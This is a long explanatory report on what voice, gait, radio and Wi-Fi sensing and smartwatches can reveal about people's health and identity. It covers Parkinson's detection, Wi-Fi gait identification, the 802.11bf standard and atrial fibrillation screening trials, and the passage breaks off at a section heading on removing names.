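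Refusals depend heavily on the trait and the model. In VoxSafeBench, GPT-4o-Audio declined 98% of questions about income but only 10.6% of those about health. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) found that simple questions about a speaker's traits led to fewer refusals than similar questions about images. In HearSay, telling six models to avoid speculating about sensitive traits raised their average refusal rate for health from 15% to 44%, but the rate for gender stayed below 1%. Developers have since released newer models, so accuracy and refusal rates may have changed.

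A model may also detect a problem without taking it into account. VoxSafeBench includes synthetic clips in which a speaker with slurred speech asks how to do something that requires a clear head, such as start a car and drive away. When asked directly, GPT-4o-Audio recognised the slurring in 93% of clips. When responding to the requests, it mentioned the speaker's condition in under 3%. Slurring can also come from a stroke, so a good assistant would need to respond to it without assuming that the speaker is drunk.

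### What home speakers do and what a patent describes

A typical smart speaker listens for a wake word, then sends the request that follows to the company's servers. Many can also learn to recognise household members by their voiceprints, which some US states regulate. Companies may keep the recordings, and police have sought them in criminal cases. Some devices also listen for health-related sounds such as coughs, though counting coughs is much simpler than working out what causes them. Google's second Nest Hub, a bedside display, launched in 2021 with an optional feature that logs coughing and snoring at night.

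An Amazon patent granted in the United States in 2018 describes a voice assistant that infers a user's physical and emotional state from speech. In its best-known example, a woman coughs and sniffles while telling the assistant she is hungry. The assistant suggests a recipe for chicken soup and then offers to order cough drops. The patent also covers using the inferred state to choose advertisements.

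A patent shows that a company thought an idea was worth protecting, but not that it built the system or that the system would work. Companies patent many things they never sell. The chicken soup example requires only a cough detector and a shop, which both already exist, and not a diagnosis. Inferring Parkinson's or depression from everyday requests would be much harder, and neither the patent nor the Nest Hub's cough log is evidence that a smart speaker does it.

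### A test in ordinary homes

For Parkinson's, researchers could place the same speaker in the homes of people just referred by doctors for a possible movement or memory disorder. Some would have Parkinson's, some dementia and some neither, so the researchers could test whether the model tells the diseases apart. Partners of similar age would make a good comparison group because they share the room, the microphone and usually the language. The researchers would need enough patients of each sex to keep the model from using sex as a clue.

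The speaker would record ordinary talk for several weeks, with the television on and visitors present if they agreed. Neurologists who had not seen the model's scores would then examine both partners. With 200 confirmed cases of Parkinson's, researchers could estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within six percentage points. They should also give everyone a short questionnaire about symptoms, to find out whether the recordings add anything to the answers.

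Studies of how alcohol affects speech need to compare each person's drunk and sober speech. Volunteers could take breath tests at set times on many evenings, including some when researchers ask them not to drink. Comparing someone's speech at 11 p.m. after drinking with their speech at the same hour on a sober night would remove much of the effect of tiredness. The sober nights should include some when the volunteer has a cold or has slept badly, because a smart speaker in a real home would have to distinguish both from intoxication.

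## What gait and radio signals tell about people who carry no device

Radio sensors detect anyone who moves or breathes within range, including people in the next room, even if they wear no watch and make no sound. Researchers have used them to measure sleep, breathing and walking at home, often in patients with Parkinson's disease. In 2025 a German team showed that ordinary Wi-Fi traffic can also be used to tell which of 161 people is walking past, at least under controlled conditions.

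### Why walking reveals both health and identity

Walking uses the brain, nerves, muscles, joints and sense of balance, so a problem with any of them can change it. Two quantities determine a person's speed:

walking speed = stride length / stride time

Parkinson's disease tends to shorten the stride more than it changes its timing, because it disrupts the brain circuits that set the size of movements. If a patient's stride shrinks from 1.3 to 1.1 metres but still takes 1.1 seconds, their walking speed falls from about 1.2 to 1.0 metres per second. Arthritis, heart failure and fear of falling also slow people down, so walking speed is a poor way to identify a particular disease, though it is a good general sign of health.

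Gait also differs between healthy people because they vary in leg length, weight, build, old injuries and habits. Many of these differences last for years, which makes them useful for identification. A recording detailed enough to follow someone's illness is therefore likely to contain clues to who they are.

Cameras can also measure gait, but a camera system still needs a way to identify who is walking. *Assessment of change in drug-induced parkinsonism in daily-life gait* describes a ceiling camera in a residential-care hallway, used to detect the slowness and stiffness that some medicines cause. Radio tags in residents' clothing started the recording as they passed. The researchers checked every video by hand and kept only uninterrupted walking in a straight line, so the gait they analysed was less varied than everyday walking.

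### How a body changes radio waves

Radio waves pass through walls but reflect off people because of the water in their bodies, according to MIT EECS's *In-home wireless device tracks disease progression in Parkinson’s patients*. A radar sends out a signal and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A radar echo from someone four metres away returns in about 27 billionths of a second. As the person walks, the delay changes, and the radar can calculate their speed from that change.

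Breathing moves the chest by only a few millimetres, too little to show up clearly in the delay. Instead, the radar measures the phase of the returning wave, meaning where it is in its cycle of peaks and troughs:

phase change, in cycles = 2 × chest movement / wavelength

At a wavelength of 5 centimetres, typical of the newest Wi-Fi bands, a 5-millimetre chest movement shifts the echo by a fifth of a cycle. A heartbeat moves the chest far less, and Oliveira and colleagues note that breathing can mask it. They add that a radar whose frequency rises and falls steadily can separate people at different distances.

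To communicate reliably, Wi-Fi devices have to measure how their surroundings change a radio signal. A router's signal reaches a laptop directly and by bouncing off walls, furniture and people. When someone walks through the room, some of these paths weaken and others appear. The laptop corrects errors by comparing the known pattern at the start of each transmission with what it received. This comparison produces channel state information (CSI), a record of how the signal changed at each of many frequencies. Few devices let other software read CSI.

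Newer routers also aim their signal at each device, a technique called beamforming that requires the device to report how the last signal arrived. These reports, called beamforming feedback, are a compressed version of CSI. Devices send them unencrypted, so a receiver within range can pick them up without joining the network. By one 2023 estimate, over half of Wi-Fi devices in use supported beamforming feedback, while fewer than 6% allowed access to CSI.

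### Parkinson's disease from breathing and walking

Dina Katabi's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did much of the early work on health. Parkinson's can weaken the breathing muscles and damage the parts of the brain that control breathing, sometimes years before tremor or stiffness appears. Yang, Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network to detect the disease from one night of breathing (*Artificial intelligence-enabled detection and assessment of Parkinson’s disease using nocturnal breathing signals*, 2022). Their data covered 7,671 people, 757 of whom had Parkinson's.

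Most of those people had worn a breathing belt in a sleep study. The radio sensor test included only 25 patients and 28 people without the disease, over 2,601 nights in total. The AUC was 0.906, with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 83%. The published margins of error are only two or three percentage points, but they appear to treat nights as independent, although many came from the same person. *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*, a 2026 review, repeats these figures and mentions 99 participants, but that is the number the team recorded by radio, and the accuracy test included 53.

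When Yang and colleagues used each person's median score across nights, the model classified all 53 people correctly. That result is not conclusive, because a method that misses one patient in nine would still find all 25 people with Parkinson's about once in 20 attempts. On breathing-belt recordings from the Mayo Clinic, which the team had not used in development, the model's sensitivity was 80% and its specificity 73%. At those rates, if 1% of users had Parkinson's, only about one in 35 of those flagged after a single night would have it.

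The model may also detect Parkinson's early. It flagged nine of 12 men who were diagnosed within about six years of their recording. But in a separate test on the same dataset, it wrongly flagged about a quarter of people without the disease, so most positive results in apparently healthy men would be false alarms.

The case for the radio sensor is stronger for people who already have a diagnosis. Doctors' ratings of symptoms vary from visit to visit, whereas a sensor can repeat its measurement every night. If the errors are independent, averaging 30 nights reduces the error by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. In about a dozen patients followed for six months or a year, the model detected worsening that doctors' scores did not. That could shorten drug trials, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small.

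A companion study by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *Monitoring Gait at Home with Radio Waves in Parkinson's Disease*, followed 50 people with and without the disease for up to a year and collected over 200,000 measurements of walking speed. Speed at home correlated strongly with doctors' ratings and rose and fell with patients' medicine. It was also more sensitive to the disease's progression than the standard rating scale.

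These studies took place in fairly quiet homes. In one of the groups that Yang and colleagues recorded, participants lived with at most one other person and one pet that moved around. The team also discarded nights when a fan or animal distorted the breathing signal.

### Later health studies

Katabi co-founded the company Emerald Innovations to bring the sensor into wider use, and several later studies rely on the same approach. He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What radio waves tell us about sleep!*, compared it with full sleep-laboratory equipment in 880 people. Their model used breathing alone to assign each half-minute to one of four stages, from waking to dreaming sleep, with an accuracy of 80.5%. Human technicians agree with one another about 83% of the time. The model detected sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops, with an AUC of 0.89. It also found average differences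 in sleep between people with and without depression, diabetes and high blood pressure. These differences are not enough to diagnose an individual, but developers might try to infer such conditions from a bedroom radar.

Researchers have since extended the approach to other conditions. *Quantifying Itch and its Impact on Sleep Using Machine Learning and Radio Signals* (2025) applies it to itching at night. The University of Glasgow's *Touch-free health monitoring could breathe new life into health diagnostics* (2026) describes a system that recognises the breathing patterns of five common lung diseases.

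Health sensing at home also has to identify the person being measured, or a partner's restless sleep could be recorded as the patient's. *Using objective measures of physical activity, sleep, and breathing for disease profiling* describes Emerald sensors in the bedrooms of people with lupus or Sjögren's disease, both disorders of the immune system. Participants agreed to sleep on a fixed side of the bed and keep pets out of the room. For the first 14 days, they also wore an ankle sensor so that the researchers could match the radio signals to the right person.

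The most direct successor on gait is *Passive sensing of gait and medication-related fluctuations in Parkinson’s disease* (2026), in which Yun, Hadjipanayi and colleagues asked 15 patients with mild symptoms and 14 healthy people to walk four metres in a laboratory furnished as a home. The patients walked about an hour after taking their medicine and again just before the next dose. Their stride length, measured by radar, differed significantly between the two occasions. A depth camera in the same room measured a similar difference, which fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

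The radar failed to measure how evenly people walked. It measured a difference of roughly 36% to 53% between the lengths of healthy participants' left and right steps, while the camera measured 1% to 5%. Yun and colleagues attribute the error to using a single radar, which measures movement along only one line.

### Alcohol and gait

Alcohol impairs balance and coordination, which is why police in many US states ask suspected drunk drivers to walk heel to toe along a line. In a 2020 laboratory study, Brian Suffoletto and colleagues gave 22 adults vodka, strapped a phone to each person's lower back and had them walk ten steps out and ten back every hour. A model using data from the phone's motion sensor correctly classified whether breath alcohol was above 0.08% about 90% of the time.

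That experiment makes it plausible that gait can reveal drunkenness, but the participants carried a device and walked on request. None of the radio studies described here tested alcohol. Drunk walking tends to be unsteady and uneven, and the radar in Yun and colleagues' study was worst at measuring unevenness. A home system would also have to distinguish drunkenness from the effects of tiredness, a sprained ankle, a sedative or a heavy shopping bag. Comparing a person's gait with their own sober gait would help, provided the system knew who was walking.

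### Recognising people by their effect on Wi-Fi

In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) tested whether beamforming feedback alone can identify someone. In November 2024 they recorded 197 people, mostly young adults, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Each participant walked back and forth 20 times at a normal pace. They then walked ten times with a backpack, ten with a crate of bottles, ten through a turnstile and ten at a faster pace. Receivers in four positions collected beamforming feedback and CSI at the same time. One was along the walking path, two faced across it at different heights, and the fourth was in the neighbouring room.

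Because of technical faults, the recordings yielded usable feedback from only 161 people and usable CSI from 170. A normal walk produced about 40 feedback reports over roughly four seconds, each containing 740 numbers. The team trained a standard neural network for sequences on 80% of the walks and tested it on the rest, without specialised signal processing. Random guessing among 161 people would be right 0.6% of the time.

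| Test | Beamforming feedback | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walks, trained on 80% of them | 99.5% | 82.4% |
| Normal walks, trained on 20% of them | Over 90% | 28% |
| Trained on the main viewpoint, tested on the others | Below 5% | Below 5% |

Feedback also worked better when the model was trained only on normal walking and then tested on the other styles. Feedback remained reliable in every style, while accuracy with CSI fell to between 50% and 60% when people carried a backpack or crate, and to about 10% when they walked fast or went through a turnstile.

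Todt and colleagues' study shows that feedback is highly identifying, but it does not show that CSI is safe. Feedback surprisingly identified people better than the CSI it is compressed from. Todt and colleagues suggest that compression removes noise, and that the 740 numbers in each feedback report describe the space in more detail than the 212 in each CSI measurement. But they attribute the poor CSI result to their deliberately simple model and the large number of people it had to tell apart. An older method designed specifically for CSI did much better on the same recordings, and feedback only matched it.

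When the team removed reports evenly from each walk and retrained the model, accuracy fell only slightly. Each report records how the body affects the signal at 74 frequencies, and successive reports overlap a great deal, so the model can do without many of them. The model also received the time between reports, which helped it allow for gaps. This matters because a home network may produce fewer than the roughly ten reports a second that the researchers obtained by generating heavy traffic.

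It may also mean that the model relies on more than gait. A few snapshots capture little of the rhythm of someone's steps but may contain a lot of information about their size and shape. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows exactly how gait affects the reports.

### What the empty-room check rules out

An accuracy of 99.5% could mean that the model identified the session instead of the person, for example because someone had moved a chair between participants or the equipment had drifted during the day. To check, the team recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before each person came in and ran the model on those recordings. If it had learned the state of the room, it should have identified the person who had just left or the one about to enter. One of its top two predictions matched either person only 2.34% of the time, compared with between 1.2% and 2.5% for random guessing,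 depending on how one counts a match.

The check is good evidence that the model did not rely on cues from the room. It is weaker evidence against cues that arrive and leave with the participant, such as shoes, a thick jacket or keys in a pocket. Each visit lasted no more than an hour, and the team split the walks at random between training and testing, so the training data usually included a walk by the same person in the same clothes, recorded minutes earlier. Thiebaud and colleagues found that heart recordings were much harder to match across sessions, and nobody knows how much accuracy would drop for Wi-Fi.

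Todt and colleagues also asked participants to avoid baggy clothes, skirts, dresses and heels, which could hide their gait. The researchers accept that this may have made the task easier, but point out that similar clothes also remove one way of telling people apart.

The test was also closed-set, so it did not measure how often the model would mistake a guest for a resident. A family is far smaller than a group of 161, but its members move around at the same time, while the participants walked alone.

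The clearest limit is the receiver's position. When the model was trained on the viewpoint along the path and tested on recordings from the others, accuracy was below 5%. Even when the training and test recordings came from the two receivers mounted one above the other, accuracy was at best just over 25%. The model seems to learn how a person disturbs one particular radio path, and the disturbance differs on other paths. Dumé (2025), in *Is your WiFi spying on you?*, reports almost perfect identification regardless of the angle, which is true only if the model has trained on that angle. A stable path could come from a television that stays in one place, but not from a laptop that moves from room to room.

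Todt and colleagues list long-term reliability, moving objects and interference from other networks as open questions. Their *BFId Dataset*, which KIT offers to researchers for non-commercial use, can't be used to test long-term reliability because it contains only one visit per person. Researchers running a proper test would need to bring the same people back weeks later in different clothes, rearrange the furniture and include strangers whom the system should reject.

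*Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) uses Wi-Fi beamforming feedback to estimate the three-dimensional position of a person's limbs and the outline of their body.

The BFId team thinks the danger comes from linking recordings. A phone that someone usually carries could tie recordings of their walk to their identity, and a system might then recognise them on a day when they had deliberately left the phone at home. The researchers worry most about authoritarian states tracking protesters. Todt acknowledges in Dumé's article that, for now, police have easier methods, such as cameras and video doorbells.

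### Defences and the Wi-Fi sensing standard

Asking devices for fewer reports would offer little protection, as the BFId experiments showed. Adding noise to the signal can confuse sensing based on CSI, but it slows the network, and researchers have tried it only on experimental radios. False feedback would also make the router aim its beam badly and lose data. Encrypting the reports would shut out eavesdroppers who lack the network's password but not whoever runs the router, and older devices might stop working with newer ones.

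*Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes altering the feedback to hide details of people and rooms while keeping the beam accurate. Unlike most earlier defences, the method has a mathematical privacy guarantee. But it can protect people only if manufacturers adopt it, and Todt points out that millions of vulnerable devices are already in use.

The industry has made sensing an official function of Wi-Fi through a standard called 802.11bf, which is meant to make sensing more reliable and let devices from different companies take part. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 802.11bf Aims to Enable a New Application of WLAN Technology* lists home security, energy management and care of older people among the uses. *IEEE 802.11bf*, by Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, adds detecting whether a user is present.

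Todt and colleagues wrote that the planned standard had no privacy protections, and urged its developers to add effective ones or abandon beamforming entirely. *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (2022) had already listed security and privacy among the features the standard's developers were discussing. The standards committee IEEE 802 published 802.11bf on 26 September 2025, more than two weeks before the conference where the BFId team presented its results, so any protection would now have to come through a later amendment or from manufacturers.

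In October 2026 the committee published another amendment, 802.11bi, on privacy. It is mainly meant to make devices harder to track, which does little to protect people who don't carry one.

### Motion sensing from internet providers

Commercial products are much simpler than the research systems. In August 2026 the US internet provider Comcast began offering motion detection on its home routers, free and without extra hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Comcast turns Xfinity routers into home motion detectors*. TechRadar's *Millions of Comcast routers may soon track their owners’ movements* reports that the feature could reach millions of routers.

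Comcast's motion-detection feature monitors the signal between the router and a connected device that stays put, such as a printer or television, according to a description quoted in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* (Schneier, 2026). The app notifies the customer when something moves near one of these devices, shows live activity and lists recent events. It has separate settings for when people are at home, asleep or away. Comcast does not guarantee the feature's performance, which depends on the layout of the home, the building materials and the position of the equipment.

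A log of movement can show when a home is empty, when its occupants go to bed and how often someone gets up at night, even if the system, as described, does not identify people or measure their health. If only one person lives there, the log is about that person, and no identification is needed. Comcast's terms also allow it to disclose the information in police investigations.

To turn this feature into BFId, a provider would need a prediction head, more detailed data from the router, labelled walks from each resident and a model that still worked after someone moved the television. Routers already handle beamforming feedback, however, so new software might supply the more detailed data without a technician visiting the home.

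### Whether sensing without a camera is private

Developers often present radio sensing as a private alternative to video. The Podium Institute at Oxford (2026), for example, writes that VitalCSI, its breathing monitor for athletes, helps preserve privacy because it records no images or sound. The monitor uses consumer Wi-Fi equipment and can work through walls. It addresses a real need, because medical staff often count breaths for 15 seconds and multiply by four, according to *VitalCSI*, the paper on the system. One miscounted breath therefore changes the rate by four breaths a minute.

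The claim is partly right. Radio signals from a bathroom do not show a face, a naked body in photographic detail or the label on a medicine bottle, and leaking them would probably be less humiliating than leaking video. *Design and Evaluation of Volunteer User Trials of Unobtrusive Vital Signs Monitoring* reports that older people in care generally like unobtrusive sensing but often have privacy concerns about cameras.

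Radio signals contain personal information even when they produce no pictures. They can reveal breathing, sleep and gait, and the BFId experiment used them to identify people almost perfectly. Todt and colleagues found that many earlier papers described their systems as privacy-preserving even though the systems were meant to identify people. Limb positions and body outlines can now be inferred from beamforming feedback, which also makes the distinction between a radio recording and an image less clear.

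In some respects, radio sensing is more intrusive than a camera. It works in the dark and through walls, and people cannot tell by looking at a router whether it is sensing them. A visitor who notices a camera can ask the host to cover it, but covering a router would not stop the sensing, and switching it off would cut off the household's internet.

A radio sensor's effect on privacy depends on what data it stores. A bedroom device that stores one breathing rate per night and discards the signal reveals far less than a video camera. If it stores the full signal, its maker could later use a new model to look for Parkinson's disease or identify who was in the bed.

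## Whether monitoring at home makes people healthier

A sensor can work well without making anyone healthier. A watch may measure the pulse correctly and alert its wearer to a disease that doctors had missed, but the wearer benefits only if earlier treatment does more good than harm. Each of these claims needs a different study. Researchers test accuracy by comparing the device with a reference such as an ECG. To show that alerts find missed disease, they have to assign people at random to monitoring or usual care and count the diagnoses in each group. To show that monitoring helps people live longer or better, they need a similar trial that follows far more people for more years, because strokes and deaths are much rarer than alerts.

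### Irregular heartbeats

In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, so blood can pool there and form clots that travel to the brain. Anticoagulants, which slow clotting, prevent about two thirds of strokes in people with a diagnosis but sometimes cause serious bleeding. Many people with the condition have no symptoms, so screening looks promising, and researchers have studied it more thoroughly than any other use of home monitoring.

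Smartwatches detect atrial fibrillation well under good conditions but less accurately in daily life. Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, combined earlier studies and found an average sensitivity of 94.8%, with large differences between brands. *Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* describes a model for Apple Watch data that had a sensitivity of 98% in patients undergoing a procedure to reset their heart rhythm, but only 67.7% in outpatients. Its specificity fell from 90.2% to 67.6%. A watch can also miss short episodes that begin and end while it is charging. Uhe (2026), in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*, reports that sensitivity in recent stroke patients depended largely on how long episodes lasted and how long people wore the watch.

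The Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, showed that watches could screen hundreds of thousands of people. Over 117 days, 2,161 of its 419,297 participants (0.52%) received a notice of an irregular pulse, according to MacRumors' *Stanford Medicine Publishes Results of Apple Heart Study* (2019). The researchers mailed ECG patches to people who had received a notice. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that 34% of the 450 people who returned usable recordings had atrial fibrillation. When a notice arrived while someone was wearing the patch, the ECG confirmed it 84% of the time. The 34% figure is lower partly because episodes come and go, so a normal week on the patch does not prove that the watch was wrong.

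People who received no notice got no patch, so the study could not measure how many cases the watch missed. It also had no control group, so it could not show whether the watch found disease sooner than doctors would have. In similar studies, ECGs confirmed 91.6% of alerts from Huawei devices and 98.2% of alerts from Fitbit devices, according to *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation*, but those figures don't show whether the devices found disease sooner either.

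LOOP, a Danish trial published in 2021, tested much more thorough monitoring. Its researchers gave some participants an implanted recorder that tracked their heart rhythm continuously for up to three years. About 6,000 people aged 70 to 90 took part, all with at least one other risk factor for stroke. After just over five years, the results per 1,000 people were:

| | Implanted recorder | Usual care |
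|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | 318 | 122 |
| Started anticoagulants | 297 | 131 |
| Had a stroke or a clot in another artery | 45 | 56 |
| Had major bleeding | 43 | 35 |

The 196 extra diagnoses came with 11 fewer strokes and eight more major bleeds, but both differences could be due to chance. STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial published the same year, had a slightly more encouraging result. It invited people aged 75 and 76 to record their own ECGs for two weeks. Over about seven years, 31.9% of those invited had a stroke, another clot or serious bleeding, or died, compared with 33.0% of those not invited. The difference was only just statistically significant.

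Later trials of two-week ECG patches found more disease but no reduction in strokes. *GUARD-AF* (American College of Cardiology, 2024) randomised 11,905 Americans aged 70 or over. Screening raised diagnoses by 52%, but the pandemic ended the trial early, and its researchers told the European Society of Cardiology (2024) that they could not say definitively whether screening reduces strokes.

AMALFI, a British trial published in October 2025, had the same difficulty. Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues, in *Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation*, posted patches to half of 5,040 people with an average age of 78. After two and a half years, 6.8% of the screened group had a diagnosis, compared with 5.4% of the others. Strokes occurred in 2.7% and 2.5%. The screened group had spent an average of only half a month longer on anticoagulants. If untreated patients would have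 strokes at a rate of 3% a year and the drugs prevent two thirds of them, the expected benefit is tiny:

extra treatment = 0.5 months × 2,520 people / 12 = 105 person-years

strokes prevented = 105 × 0.03 × 2/3 ≈ 2

Each group had more than 60 strokes, so chance could easily hide a difference of two strokes, which makes the result weak evidence about whether treatment works. The result is still good evidence that a single two-week test changes treatment very little. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a plan to follow participants for five years, until February 2027.

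A watch can monitor people for much longer than a patch. In the Dutch EQUAL trial, doctors assigned 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to wear an Apple Watch for six months or receive usual care. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the control group. This is strong evidence that monitoring with a watch detects atrial fibrillation that usual care misses, at least over six months. But the trial was far too small to measure a health benefit. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, one person in the watch group had a stroke and another died of a cardiovascular cause, while two people in the control group had heart attacks.

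Heartline, a US study of 34,244 people aged 65 or over, should be more informative. *The Heartline experience* reports that researchers assigned watches to three participants for every one who went without. They used education, reminders and reward points to encourage participants to respond to alerts, so participants may have done so more often than ordinary buyers would. The study ended in January 2025, and TCTMD expected results in March 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

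Treating brief episodes of atrial fibrillation has a smaller net benefit than treating the kind doctors usually find. In ARTESiA, a 2023 trial in people whose pacemakers or similar implants had detected short episodes, the anticoagulant apixaban lowered the yearly rate of strokes and other clots to 0.78%, from 1.24% with aspirin, but raised the rate of major bleeding to 1.71%, from 0.94%. Many strokes disable people permanently, so apixaban may still be worthwhile for some patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests screening people aged 65 to 74, who bleed less often than the very old and have more years of healthy life to lose to a stroke.

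The clearest evidence that a watch improves health comes from people who already knew they had atrial fibrillation. In a 2026 trial by Ahluwalia and colleagues, patients who recorded ECGs on an Apple Watch after a procedure to correct their heart rhythm had 54% fewer unplanned hospital admissions than patients with standard follow-up (American College of Cardiology, *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation*, 2026). A quick recording may have let doctors deal with symptoms without admitting the patient. Because patients took the recordings themselves, the trial is better evidence for using a watch to manage known disease than for passive screening.

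### High blood pressure

Apple's hypertension alert could improve health in a simpler way. A cheap cuff can confirm an alert, and treating high blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks. The alert misses more than half of people with hypertension. In Apple's validation study, it detected 54% of the more severe (stage 2) cases and 30% of the milder ones.

A likelihood ratio shows how much a result should change someone's estimate of their risk. Epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) gives ratios of 5.35 for an alert and 0.64 for no alert. They multiply the odds, which are the chance of having the condition divided by the chance of not having it:

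odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

If 30% of wearers have undiagnosed hypertension, close to the share in Apple's study, the odds that a given wearer has it are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. An alert raises the odds to 2.3, a probability of about 70%, while the absence of an alert lowers them to 0.27, a probability of about 21%. An alert is therefore a good reason to use a cuff, but the remaining 21% risk makes the absence of an alert a poor reason to skip it.

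ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* reports this concern from the researcher Adam Bress. Apple responds that it reminds users during setup that not everyone with hypertension will get an alert, but users may not remember this a year later. The alert could help people who never check their blood pressure, but it could also harm people who stop checking because they own a watch. Apple's study measured neither effect because it tested only the alert's accuracy and did not follow people into treatment.

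### Older people and bowel disease

There is much less trial evidence for the other sensors. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that clinically validated home systems "remain limited", and validation usually shows only that a system is accurate.

England's Whole System Demonstrator, a large trial that began in 2008, tested home monitoring in people with care needs or chronic illness. One part compared usual care with alarms and sensors installed at home, including fall detectors and bed sensors, in about 2,600 people who needed social care. Within a year, 46.8% of the monitored group and 49.2% of the control group went into hospital, a difference that could be due to chance. Another part covered people with diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and the monitored group took their own readings for staff to review. Within a year, 4.6% of the monitored group died, compared with 8.3%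 of the control group. The readings were not passive, but each concerned a known illness that staff knew how to treat.

A correct alert can also come too late to help. In a 2012 trial in a US hospital, Shorr and colleagues greatly increased the use of alarms that sound when a patient leaves a bed or chair, and the number of falls did not drop. Someone can fall before a nurse reaches the room, and help would usually take longer to reach a person living alone. A fall detector may still help by shortening the time someone spends on the floor.

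A toilet that tests urine for infection could do harm. Between a quarter and a half of women in long-term care have bacteria in their urine without being ill, and antibiotics generally do not help them. A test strip that detects signs of bacteria would flag many of these women, so a care home that acted on every alert would give many of them unnecessary antibiotics.

None of the toilet studies described earlier measured whether users became healthier. The closest evidence on bowel disease comes from a 2017 Dutch trial in 909 people with inflammatory bowel disease. Those who reported symptoms through an online system had about half as many hospital admissions as those with standard care. A stool camera might make such reports easier or more reliable, but it would not necessarily have the same effect. Trials have also shown that screening with chemical tests for hidden blood reduces deaths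 from bowel cancer, but camera makers have yet to show that their devices can find hidden blood.

### Harms and the replies to them

False alarms waste time and money. In EQUAL, 17 of the 37 people whose watch ECG was first labelled as atrial fibrillation did not have it. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *An Apple (Watch) a Day* describes a 2020 case in which a patient's alerts led to repeated, needless visits to doctors and emergency departments. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* estimates that half a billion watches worldwide have a pulse sensor. If 0.5% of their wearers received an alert and two weeks of ECG monitoring, someone would have to review 35 million days of recordings.

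Emergency visits in EQUAL were slightly less common in the watch group (5.9%, compared with 8.3%), though this could be chance. Trained nurses reviewed each recording within 24 hours and discussed suspicious ones with a cardiologist, so the result may not apply to people who buy a watch in a shop and get alerts without that review.

Alerts can also frighten people. T. Jared Bunch, a cardiologist who helps lead Heartline, told TCTMD that doctors must weigh this anxiety against the benefits, though he expects better technology to reduce wrong readings. Monitoring can also reassure people, and a normal ECG may have kept some patients in Ahluwalia and colleagues' trial out of hospital. But those patients already had a reason to worry, whereas a passive alert can worry someone who felt well.

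Better accuracy would not prevent overdiagnosis, the discovery of a real condition that would never have harmed the person. LOOP probably caused considerable overdiagnosis, since diagnoses more than doubled while strokes fell modestly at most. In AMALFI, 55% of the people whose patch detected atrial fibrillation were in that rhythm less than a tenth of the time. Doctors could monitor people with brief episodes and treat only those who develop longer ones. In EQUAL, though, everyone diagnosed started anticoagulants, so doctors may not wait as often as they could.

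Accuracy may also differ between groups. Apple's alert was less sensitive in people under 60 and in those with a lower body mass index, though it gave them fewer false alarms. Apple found no clinically meaningful difference by skin tone after adjusting for age, weight and blood pressure. But people with the two darkest skin types made up 15.1% of everyone enrolled and only 12.2% of those with usable data, so the analysis apparently left out about a third of them, compared with about one in seven of the other participants. This estimate is uncertain because Apple's table also implies that the analysis included more women than the whole study did, which is impossible. These participants could have been left out because cuff readings were missing or because darker skin gives a weaker optical signal. If the signal was the cause, the published accuracy excludes people for whom the watch works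 worst.

### Trials that would settle the question

Several current trials will not show whether screening for atrial fibrillation prevents strokes. UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026) announces a trial comparing two home blood-pressure monitors, one of which also detects atrial fibrillation, but the trial's goal is faster diagnosis. Researchers would need about 28,000 people in each group to detect a fall in strokes from 5% to 4.5% over five years. EQUAL's investigators hope two other trials, REGAL and SAFER, will show whether treating cases found by screening helps.

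For blood pressure, a much smaller trial would be enough. Researchers could give everyone a watch, switch on the alerts for a random half, and measure blood pressure with a cuff six months later. For the other half, the software would record alerts without showing them. Suppose 30% of participants have hypertension, half of those correctly alerted start treatment, and treatment lowers their blood pressure by 10 points. Average blood pressure across everyone with alerts switched on would fall by only about 0.6 points, and researchers would need around 9,000 people in each half to detect that. If they compared only the people whose watches did or would have alerted them, the difference would be about 3.5 points, and enrolling about 1,600 people in each half would be enough. Researchers would give the group without alerts their results after six months, but would immediately tell anyone with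 a dangerously high reading.

Researchers could test sensors in care homes by installing the same system in every home and choosing at random which homes' staff see the alerts. They would count injuries from falls, hospital admissions and courses of antibiotics. A trial of stool cameras could use the same design in people with inflammatory bowel disease, counting flare-ups that require steroids or a hospital stay.

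## Whether technical safeguards keep the data private

Makers of home sensors and researchers try to prevent misuse of the recordings by removing names, encrypting the data, processing it inside the device, or training models without gathering everyone's recordings in one place. Each method protects the data from particular people, such as an eavesdropper or a thief, but leaves it open to others.

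### Removing names

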